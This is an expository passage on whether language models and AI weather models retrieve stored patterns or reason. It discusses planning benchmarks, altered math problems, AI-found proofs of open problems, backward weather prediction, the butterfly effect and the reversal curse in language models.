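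| Solver | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| Fast Downward, a conventional planning program | 600 | 600 |

Giving GPT-4 a worked example raised its score on the disguised problems to only 26. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded from the sharp drop in performance that the models have an "essentially approximate retrieval nature."

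Retrieval could in principle handle puzzles of this size. Five blocks can be arranged in only 501 ways, which gives about 250,000 pairs of start and finish, few enough to store, whereas twenty blocks have about 3 × 10^20 arrangements. A good score on the small puzzles is therefore weak evidence of planning, and the low scores on the disguised versions suggest that whatever these models had learned depended heavily on the wording.

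### Unusual number bases and altered word problems

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) changed the convention behind each task instead of its vocabulary. In one of its 11 tasks, a model adds two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 11 or 16. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a carry is worth nine instead of ten. The sum 47 + 35 is therefore 83, because 7 + 5 makes one nine to carry, with three left over. A model that reproduces the base-10 answer would write 82.

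Models may well answer two-digit addition problems from memory. Earlier researchers had reported near-perfect scores for GPT-3, but others had found that models calculate better with numbers that are common in their training text. To check that a model understood the unusual base, Wu and colleagues also asked it which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 40 follows 38.

GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM-2 could do some of the altered tasks but did consistently worse than under the usual conventions. They added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Someone who understands carrying should find base 9 about as easy as base 8, so the difference suggests that the models' skill came more from practice with particular bases than from a general rule. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) concludes from this work that the models had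 some abstract skill but often relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer well.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made smaller changes. It turned grade-school word problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed. It fell much further, by up to 65 percent, when the problem also contained a detail that seemed relevant but wasn't. In an invented example, a baker sells 12 rolls on Monday, 15 on Tuesday and twice Monday's number on Wednesday, and three of Wednesday's rolls are a little small. The baker sold 51 rolls in total, but a solver that uses every number might subtract three and answer 48.

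The drop from new numbers could have other causes. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder. Scores also vary by chance. On 100 questions, a model that is right 90 percent of the time will typically score about 3 percentage points above or below its true level. The irrelevant detail has a larger effect that is harder to explain away, although school problems rarely include an unneeded number, and a pupil might well subtract the three rolls too. Both studies describe models from 2024 or earlier, so they show only what those models depended on.

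### Harder to read, or harder to solve?

The same doubt applies to Mystery Blocksworld. A person reading "feast object b from object c" for the first time would probably make mistakes too, and would want to translate it into blocks on paper. A low score could mean that the solver misread the problem rather than that it cannot plan.

The disguise caused trouble unrelated to planning. A safety filter blocked all of the answers from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, presumably because of words such as "attack" and "pain."

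Valmeekam and colleagues tested the objection by giving GPT-4 a full dictionary of the disguised terms, in which "harmony", for example, stood for an empty hand. They also suggested that it think in terms of blocks. GPT-4 still solved only about 10 percent of the disguised problems, compared with 35 percent of the plain ones. If the strange words had been the only obstacle, the dictionary should have closed most of the gap, since language models translate well between equivalent descriptions.

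This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4's skill depended on the wording. But keeping track of the translations through a whole plan is harder than having a dictionary, and the standard prompt asked only for the list of actions. A person under the same conditions would have to translate and plan without notes.

Reasoning models write notes as they work. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first of them, took an average of 40 seconds on a plain problem and 83 seconds on a disguised one. People would slow down too. If a solver takes longer on a disguised problem but still solves it, the disguise made the problem harder to read, but the method still worked. If the solver fails, it's harder to tell whether the problem was too hard to read or the method didn't work.

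### From o1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview within a week of its release in September 2024. It solved 587 of the 600 plain problems and 317 of the disguised ones. PlanBench had been public for two years, so the model might have been trained on its odd vocabulary. To rule this out, they wrote another version in which every term was a random string, so that "feast" became wio5amhq7814n006. The model solved 224 of these problems, while earlier models had solved none. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) also reports that the model solved 94 percent of the plain problems and 52 percent of the disguised ones in another kind of puzzle, which had more possible moves at each step.

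The model also did much worse on larger puzzles. Its accuracy fell from 97.8 percent on small problems to 23.6 percent on 110 undisguised problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions took 20 to 40 steps. A small, constant risk of error at each step can't explain this drop. If a typical small problem takes eight steps, a success rate of 97.8 percent implies that each step is right about 99.7 percent of the time, and a 30-step plan should then succeed about 92 percent of the time. The model was evidently much worse at choosing each step in a large puzzle. Kambhampati's account predicts such a decline, but the researchers also noticed that this early version seemed to be limited in how much it could write before answering.

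The model also had trouble with goals that no plan could reach. It recognized only 27 of 100 such problems as impossible and gave a complete but useless plan for 54. In the version with random strings, it wrongly declared 11.5 percent of the solvable problems impossible. Valmeekam and colleagues found some of its justifications creative, such as counting a block as being on top of another because a third block lay between them.

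At least one more recent model can solve nearly all of the original test. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97 percent of the problems across four PlanBench tasks, including Mystery Blocksworld, without the planning method that the paper proposes. Its scores varied so little between tasks that it must have solved roughly 95 percent or more of the disguised problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much worse without the method.

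A public test from 2022 may by now be in the training data, so new problems are better evidence. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 problems in eight kinds of puzzle from an international planning competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. They then replaced every name with a random string and tested the models again, without tools. A validation program checked every plan.

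| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 solved none of the problems once they were disguised, while DeepSeek-R1 solved about 41 percent fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only about 6 percent fewer. Newer models still benefit from meaningful names but depend on them much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more before answering the disguised problems.

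A learned measure of similarity could in principle still work on the disguised puzzles, because it may compare structure instead of words. Corrêa and colleagues found signs of this in the model's written reasoning, which sometimes identified the puzzle behind the random strings, such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid. The model recognized four of the eight puzzles consistently and the other four never. But the disguise did not hurt its performance more on the unrecognized puzzles, as it should have if recognition explained its success. The number of problems it solved fell from 141 to 134 on the unrecognized puzzles, about 5 percent, and from 104 to 97 on the recognized ones, about 7 percent.

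The model's written reasoning also shows how it can solve Blocksworld problems far too large to store. It often puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks from the bottom up. This strategy takes at most four actions per block and works for any number of blocks. It is well known, so the model could have learned it from a textbook, much as Ruis and colleagues found models learning a slope formula from code. To carry it out on an unfamiliar arrangement of hundreds of blocks, the model still has to apply a rule rather than look up an answer.

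### Guesses with an external checker

Kambhampati changed his description of the models as these results came in. In September 2024, he and his coauthors called earlier models "approximate retrievers" but described o1 as apparently trained to be an "approximate reasoner." They guessed that o1 worked somewhat like AlphaGo, which learned to choose good moves in the board game Go, except that o1's moves were steps of written reasoning. The 2025 account, in which training compiles a checker's verdicts into retrieval, partly reversed this view, and by 2026 he placed the models between pattern matching and reasoning.

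His view of how to use a retriever has changed less. In what his group calls LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan and a separate program checks it. If the program finds an error, the model tries again, and the system outputs only plans that pass. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, this system solved 82 percent of a sample of Blocksworld problems and 70 percent of problems about moving packages between cities in earlier tests.

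If each guess is right with probability p, and the guesses are independent, at least one of n guesses is right with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

GPT-4 solved 35 percent of the plain problems, so four independent guesses would include a correct one about 82 percent of the time. In practice, the same mistakes recur across guesses, but the checker's error messages can improve later ones. On the disguised problems, where GPT-4 solved 1 in 600, it would need about 416 independent guesses for a 50 percent chance of getting one right.

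A checker can turn a mediocre guesser into a reliable solver, but it helps little if the guesser is almost never right. A program that chose at random among five moves at each step would have to try about 10^14 sequences to find one particular 20-step plan. It is therefore harder to attribute the reasoning to the checker when a problem requires better guesses.

Mathematics suits this arrangement because proofs are much easier to check than to find. Proof checkers such as Lean verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls that if P = NP, there would be an efficient method for finding anything that can be checked efficiently, including a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Nobody has such a method, but by 2026 AI models were finding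 proofs without one.

### Theorems with no proof to recall

An unsolved problem is the most demanding kind of changed question because no solution exists to store, but a problem thought to be unsolved may already have a published solution. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them had already appeared in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). A model may have recalled those solutions from papers that specialists had overlooked.

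A model is much less likely to have recalled a solution when an expert is still working on the problem. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had spent several weeks on an open problem when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. Famous problems are also good tests, because many specialists would have noticed an existing solution.

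One such problem concerned 3-SAT, a basic puzzle in logic. It asks whether one can set n variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition has a form such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true." Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. OpenAI refuted it independently. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's paper grows no faster than a constant times

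n × log log n / √(log n).

The factor after n shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 2^16, and 0.5 only when n is 2^256. Fortnow doesn't expect the method to beat the programs people use for such problems in practice.

The 3-SAT result is hard to explain as a blend of the training text, because much of that text assumed the opposite. For more than 25 years, researchers had used the hypothesis to derive results about how hard other problems are, and a system that simply continued the literature would have kept assuming it. An internal Claude model instead found the core algorithm on 16 October 2026, after producing 14 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels, with no human input.

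The ideas may still have come from existing work. The paper cites 92 sources, on subjects as different as logic algorithms, tensor networks and the octonions, a system of eight-dimensional numbers. Some of these sources may only provide context, since Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on the presentation. But Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, so at least some specialists could quickly understand and rework the argument.

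In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP. It compares two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with some minus signs in the determinant and none in the permanent. The determinant needs relatively few additions and multiplications. The proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size n. Anthropic's lower bound is

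exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)),

for some constant c, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that both proofs seem to use a difficult form of compression and then finish with diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book." Diagonalization builds an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Georg Cantor used it in the nineteenth century to show that no list can contain all the real numbers. The difficulty lay in finding a way to apply this textbook technique. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research program aimed at a closely related question. The models would probably have started with it if they had followed the approach most closely associated with the problem.

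The invariant subspace problem is another case in which models had something to build on. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation with complex numbers leaves at least one line in place, although it may stretch or rotate points along that line. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has well-defined lengths and angles. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample, a transformation that leaves no closed subspace in place except the zero point and the whole space.

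Mathematicians already had counterexamples to the invariant subspace problem in some Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. A model that only recalled one of these would not have answered the question for Hilbert spaces. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. It also rebuilt the proof, which passed three independent checkers.

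The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October is the best evidence so far that the models invent techniques as well as combine them. The conjecture concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solution to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years, reports that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of two codes already established in the field. A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy to reveal errors. Moshkovitz wrote this on the first night, when hardly anyone had understood the proof, and a closer reading may connect the code to older ideas.

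### What recombination still rules out

In 2021, critics called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) uses the phrase ironically. The evidence rules out the claim that models can only repeat or blend stored answers, but it is consistent with a weaker claim that they recall techniques instead of answers, try many combinations, and keep the ones that pass a check.

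Some facts fit this description well. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, but Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that these were under 10 percent of the problems it had given the system, so the published proofs are the successes from a much larger set of attempts. Checking also matters. Aaronson observes that by late November, none of the AI results with a formal Lean proof had needed to be withdrawn, while several without one had. People can also do the checking. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote that AI had generated the main ideas for their new method of finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, and that they had verified and simplified those ideas.

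But the weaker claim is much less deflationary than the original account of approximate retrieval. Two proofs can't be averaged into a new one the way two January days can be averaged into a plausible forecast. A new proof requires working out which technique fits the problem and adapting it until every step holds, and random combinations would almost never pass the checker. Human mathematicians also borrow techniques, try many ideas and throw most of them away.

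The weaker claim can still be tested. If the models only recombine known techniques, they should fail on problems that need a technique with no precedent. Fortnow believes that P versus NP is such a problem and that AI won't come up with the necessary techniques on its own. This prediction could turn out to be wrong, but people would have to agree in advance on what counts as a new technique. Otherwise a defender of the claim could always find some precedent, just as one could call any trained skill retrieval. Fortnow is also cautious about his own forecasts. In 2022 he thought that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs, and less than five years later it was finding the proofs itself.

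If the models' success depends on checking many guesses, they should also do worse where checks are slow, expensive or unreliable. AI research is a useful test of this, because experiments take time and computing power, and a higher score may be a fluke.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that most existing tests use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, and that agents now make progress on them. In two case studies of unpublished research questions, agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The agents had no program to check whether their work answered the question, so they had to judge that themselves. Two failures are weak evidence, though, since OpenAI's system also failed on more than 90 percent of its open mathematical problems.

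## Prediction run backward in time and from slightly altered starts

Researchers can test whether a predictor can handle something new by changing the question. They can also keep the subject familiar and have it predict backward, from today's weather to yesterday's or from a word to the one before it. Or they can alter the starting state very slightly and measure how the prediction changes.

A forecaster can also use an archive backward, estimating yesterday's weather by finding a past day like today and looking up the day before it. Running the equations of the atmosphere backward doesn't work, because friction and mixing constantly smooth out small differences, and the reversed calculation has to restore them.

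### Why the equations fail in reverse

Hassanzadeh and colleagues use the spread of heat as the simplest example. In a metal bar, a ripple in temperature shrinks over time t by the factor

exp(−κk²t),

where κ measures how well the bar conducts heat and k is larger for narrower ripples. Reversing time turns the minus into a plus, so ripples grow, and narrow ones grow fastest. Suppose a broad ripple takes an hour to shrink by a factor of 2.7. One that is ten times narrower changes 100 times as fast. In reverse, a rounding error of one part in 10^16, typical of computer arithmetic, would swell to the size of the real signal in about 22 minutes.

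Chaos makes backward prediction even harder. In Lorenz's three-variable system from 1963, small errors grow in one direction at a rate of 0.91 per unit of time and shrink in another at a rate of 14.57. When the system runs backward, the shrinking direction becomes the growing one, so errors grow 16 times faster than in a forecast and push the state off the attractor.

### Forty years of weather in reverse

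Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on the same 40 years of ERA5. One learned to predict the next day's weather from the current day's. For the other, they swapped the input and output, so it learned to produce a backcast, a prediction of the past from the present. They then ran each network repeatedly on its own output.

A prediction counted as skillful while its map of the 500-hPa surface had a correlation above 0.6 with the real map, after the seasonal norm was subtracted from both. The forecasts stayed skillful for 9.1 days and the backcasts for 6.5. The two networks were about equally accurate over a single step, so the gap built up over many steps.

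The gap between forecasts and backcasts was larger in data from PlaSim, a simplified climate model that runs without observations, so it isn't a side effect of the way ERA5 blends observations in. In ERA5, forecasts lasted 1.53 times as long as backcasts in the tropics and 1.35 to 1.39 times as long in the middle latitudes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues expected the difference to be greater in the tropics because heating and mixing in tropical storms are especially hard to undo.

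The backcasting network avoids the runaway growth because it uses regression instead of running the equations in reverse. It was trained only on states on the attractor, and it estimates which earlier state best fits the present map. An analog forecaster who looked up the day before each match would be doing a crude version of the same regression.

A calculation with the earlier rule, 4x(1 − x), suggests that such a forecaster would probably also do worse backward than forward. Suppose the present value is 0.84, the previous one was 0.30, and the nearest archived value is 0.85. Copying the value that followed 0.85 gives a forecast error of only 0.03. But the archived 0.85 may have come from either 0.306 or 0.694, and in the second case the backcast is off by 0.39. Averaging the two possible pasts gives 0.5, which would have led to 1 instead of 0.84. Friction has a similar effect in the atmosphere.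 The shorter range of the backcasts is therefore not evidence against retrieval.

### Networks that see every scale

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the success of backcasting to coarse-graining, the loss of small, fast motions from the training data. They tested this on a version of Lorenz-96 in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks, half to forecast and half to backcast. Some were trained on only the slow variables and others on all 264, with time steps equivalent to between 36 minutes and 6 hours of weather. The table compares the two extremes with the true equations.

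| | Slow variables only, 6-hour steps | All variables, 36-minute steps | True equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a tiny error in the slow variables to grow by a factor of 2.7 | 1.8 days | 4.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Running backward | Skillful | Blows up | Blows up |
| Do smaller errors grow faster? | No | Yes | Yes |

The network with complete data behaved much more like the real system, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the fast motions on the slow ones but not the rapid error growth that the fast motions cause.

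Rapid error growth may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. After a single 36-minute step, the network given all the variables already had about seven times the error of the network given only the slow ones. It was the same size but had to predict 256 more variables, so it may have learned the slow ones less well.

Even so, the network's rate of error growth is good evidence that it learned some dynamics. Copying the nearest recorded state would normally give no growth, since a tiny change in the start rarely changes which state is nearest. The network's rate was close to the true one, as expected of a predictor that has captured how the system responds to small changes. But the rates are averages over 20 starting states, so the response could have been wrong for some of them.

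Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether AI weather models learn the dynamics of the atmosphere or learn weather "the way one learns a video", which plays backward as easily as forward. They reject the video comparison, although skillful backcasting seems to support it. Other tests show that the models learn some dynamics, and the same design loses its backcasting skill when the training data are more complete. They argue that the models learn a real system, but one that is easier to reverse than the atmosphere because the data leave so much out.

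### The butterfly effect

In ordinary chaos, small errors grow at the same rate whatever their size, so each tenfold improvement in the starting measurements extends the forecast by the same amount. In the butterfly effect in the strict sense, smaller errors grow faster, so each tenfold improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before, and no improvement can extend it beyond a fixed limit.

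In an invented example, errors in ordinary chaos double every day, so each tenfold reduction in the initial error extends the forecast by the same amount of time. Under the butterfly effect, each further tenfold reduction extends it by half as much as the one before.

| Improvement in the starting measurements | Days gained, ordinary chaos | Days gained, butterfly effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.3 |
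| 100 times | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| Without end | No limit | 6.6 |

In the atmosphere, the fastest growth of small starting differences begins in rain clouds. The differences spread outward through waves and the air flowing out of the cloud tops, and after about two weeks they affect even the largest weather patterns.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that very small starting errors did not grow rapidly in Pangu-Weather the way they do in physics-based models. If that were correct, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. When the starting errors were as large as those in present-day measurements, Pangu-Weather's results largely agreed with those of physics-based models.

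The follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), compared six AI models with ICON, a physics-based model. Each model ran from five starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the current uncertainty about the weather. In the most detailed version of ICON, the variance of the wind across the five forecasts rose about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Coarser versions implied a limit of 12 to 13 days on useful forecasts.

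Differences between forecasts again showed no fast early growth in Pangu-Weather and Aurora. They showed some in GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, but it came from numerical noise. The differences appeared almost everywhere in these four models, whereas in ICON they grew where it was raining. The fast growth in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors, which calculate with less precision. After about two days, differences grew at similar rates in all the AI models and in ICON.

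The missing butterfly effect hardly affects everyday forecasts yet because, as Sidik (2023) explains in *AI meets its match*, the effect is still negligible compared with errors in measuring the atmosphere.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer models that produce a range of possible outcomes. In all four, the differences between forecasts shifted toward larger scales over time, as they should. There is less evidence on rapid early growth because, at scales of about 400 kilometers, three of the models started with differences already near their maximum, which left little room for growth. Only NeuralGCM's ensemble version started well below the maximum, and its differences did not grow quickly.

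### Why the butterfly is missing

Selz and Craig blame the training data, since models of very different designs all failed. The errors in the maps used for training are about a thousand times larger than the differences between the starting states in their test. A network trained on such maps learns to predict the average outcome over all the true states that a map could represent. Two nearly identical maps could represent nearly the same set of true states, so the network gives nearly the same forecast for both.

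Hassanzadeh and colleagues agree that the data are responsible but blame coarse-graining instead. Their PlaSim and Lorenz-96 data had no observation errors, yet models trained on coarse versions of the data still lacked the butterfly effect. Training on squared error, which favors the average outcome, can't be the main cause, because all 12 Lorenz-96 networks used it and some showed butterfly-like growth.

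Hassanzadeh and colleagues also tested this on Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separately trained networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasters normally use the shorter steps only to fill in the hours between longer ones, but this test ran each network on its own. With the 24-hour step, small differences grew slowly and at a rate that didn't depend on their size. With the 1-hour step, smaller differences grew faster, and the growth began at small scales and spread to larger ones. Shortening the step from 24 hours to 1 also reduced the range of skillful forecasts from 9.3 to 2.0 days.

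The researchers don't claim that this is the real butterfly effect. The fastest growth didn't always occur where it was raining, and the 1-hour network produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. It also runs 24 times for each forecast day, which gives its errors more chances to accumulate. The loss of skill is therefore weaker evidence for the coarse-graining explanation than the change in how differences grow is.

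### What an analog forecaster would find

None of these studies put an analog method through the same tests, but we can work out how one would behave. If the forecaster copies a single analog, five almost identical starts would usually give five identical forecasts. Occasionally one start would match a different past day most closely, and its forecast would jump away from the others.

Averaged over many starting days, these rare jumps could look like a butterfly effect. Suppose a change of 0.001 switches the analog in one case in 1,000, and each switch moves the forecast by 1. The average squared difference then rises from 0.000001 to about 0.001, a factor of 1,000. If a change of 0.0001 causes a switch in one case in 10,000, the factor is 10,000. Smaller errors would appear to grow faster, although the error does not grow in a typical case. Researchers can detect this by looking at individual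 forecasts as well as averages.

Pangu-Weather with its 24-hour step doesn't behave like this, since small differences grow steadily at the same rate whatever their size. The 1-hour version doesn't fit the copying explanation either, because its differences begin at small scales, whereas switching to another day's map would change weather patterns of every size at once. These results count strongly against the idea that the model copies a single past map.

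Smooth responses to slightly altered starts don't count against a weighted average of past outcomes, which also responds smoothly. If the archive holds many cases close to the present state on all sides, the average even changes at nearly the correct rate, because altering the start gives more weight to cases whose outcomes are shifted in the right direction. No archive is that dense for the whole globe, where one close match might take 10^30 years to appear, but an archive of the weather over a small area might be.

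Selz and Craig regard purely data-driven weather models as "a revival of the idea of forecasting by finding close analogs." They think it likely that the models find local analogs and generalize from them cleverly, and that learning the butterfly effect would take much closer local analogs than the training data contain. Their measurements are compatible with this account, but also with a network that has learned a general rule for the large-scale weather, because either would respond smoothly to small changes in the starting state and miss processes that don't appear in the data.

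### A different set of equations?

An AI weather model might also follow a general rule that isn't the one in the textbooks. Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, suggest that such models solve physical equations of an unfamiliar kind. In many of these networks, each point on the model's grid has a long list of numbers that describes the weather there. Each layer of the network adds a correction to the list:

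new list = old list + correction.

Craig and colleagues treat each list as the position of a particle in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. The particles influence each other, even over long distances, and move a little with every layer. The researchers hypothesize that the particles move "downhill" toward the lowest value of a quantity the network has learned, which they call a free energy by analogy with physics. The particles' final positions give the forecast for the next step. All of this movement happens within a single forecast step, so it doesn't simulate the air moving hour by hour.

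One piece of evidence is that different networks represent the atmosphere in similar ways. In slides on the same work, Craig and colleagues compare which weather states GraphCast and Aurora treat as similar. The two models scored about 0.5 at a midlatitude location in winter and 0.8 at a tropical one, on a measure that gave about 0.95 for different versions of GraphCast. These figures are preliminary, and each covers a single place in one month. The similarity could arise because both networks found the same physical law, but networks that retrieved past states using similar learned measures of similarity would also score well.

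Craig and colleagues also expect the largest corrections to come first and to affect the largest weather patterns. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) checked this by turning the lists from intermediate layers back into weather maps. In GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather (which has a coarser grid and took far less computation to train), early layers mostly changed large patterns and later ones added finer detail. The large-scale winds and pressures were in physical balance throughout, while the smaller scales came into balance in the later layers.

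This order is consistent with the downhill hypothesis but isn't unique to it, since the patch-copying image method described earlier also works from large neighborhoods to small ones. Beylich and colleagues list interpolation between training cases, the known equations and a new form of physics as possible explanations of what the models learn. A stronger test would be to derive the free energy from one set of forecasts and use it to predict how the network responds to new ones. Craig and colleagues still describe the form of the free energy, and the physical meaning of the numbers in each list, as open questions.

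### Predicting the previous word

The same reversal is easy with text. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos et al., 2024) describes training two copies of a network with the same settings on the same text, except that one receives each stretch in reverse and so learns to predict the previous token.

A table of word counts gives a whole phrase the same probability in either direction. Suppose 50 of 1,000 two-word phrases begin with "Mount", 10 of these are "Mount Everest", and no other phrases end in "Everest". The forward calculation multiplies 50/1,000 for "Mount" by 10/50 for "Everest" after it. The backward calculation multiplies 10/1,000 for "Everest" by 10/10 for "Mount" before it, and both results are 1/100.

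*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that next-token training is "direction-blind", because the best achievable score is the same for forward and reversed text. On this view, larger models improve by memorizing more of the statistics of text, without learning that causes come before effects.

The symmetry applies to the best achievable score, but one direction may be harder for a real network to learn. For example, a text might contain many lines such as "101 × 103 = 10403". A network that reads forward can finish a new line by multiplying, while one that reads backward has to factor 10403, which is much harder for large numbers. A forward network that did consistently better on such lines would be calculating something that a table of counts can't provide. In ordinary prose, a gap between the two directions would be harder to interpret, since many features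 of grammar and word order could cause it.

### The reversal curse

A single network trained in the usual direction may be unable to use a fact in reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes a test of the reversal curse that used invented celebrities. Some training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." Others, about different people, put the description first. The researchers paired names and descriptions at random, so a model could learn the pairings only from these sentences. A model with the curse can complete the sentence about Barrington but fails to produce her name when asked who directed the film.

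This looks like an archive that files each continuation under the text that came before it. Someone who understood the sentence could say both who directed the film and which film Barrington directed. The archive explanation also fits the finding by Grosse and colleagues that a training passage had almost no influence on an answer when its phrases came in the opposite order.

The reversal curse supports retrieval as an account of how models store facts, but it is weaker evidence about how they handle problems that need a rule. A person who can multiply may still be unable to factor large numbers. Similarly, Hassanzadeh and colleagues had to train a separate network for backcasts, but this does not imply that the forecasting network only looks things up. Reversing a fact is different because it needs no calculation, and the model only has to find the same link from the other end.

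The reversal curse also limits what we can conclude from the symmetry of word counts. *Reversal Invariance* holds that a model learns the correlations in both directions equally. That may be true of two networks trained in opposite directions, but a single network that can answer from the name and not from the description has clearly not learned the correlations in both directions.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) extends the definition to any relation with an inverse, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of", and attributes the curse partly to the training objective. Next-token training teaches a model to predict the description from the name but never requires the reverse. If the objective is the cause, different training could change this one-way storage.

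Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text once in the normal order and once reversed. They kept names and other chosen phrases intact, so the reversed sentence about Barrington would begin with the film's title and end with "Daphne Barrington." With the same total computation as ordinary training, this gave far better results on reversed questions. They note that the curse persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order.

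The improvement on reversed questions is expected if facts are stored as sequences, since the models didn't work out the missing direction and improved once the training text supplied it. But when Golovneva and colleagues added reversed copies to the unchanged original text, the models also did better on standard tasks. A table that lists only what follows each run of words would not do better on those tasks with reversed text added, so the two directions may share some of what the network learns, though the extra computation might also explain the gain. In weather, a preliminary network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained in both directions was no more accurate than their separate networks for each direction.
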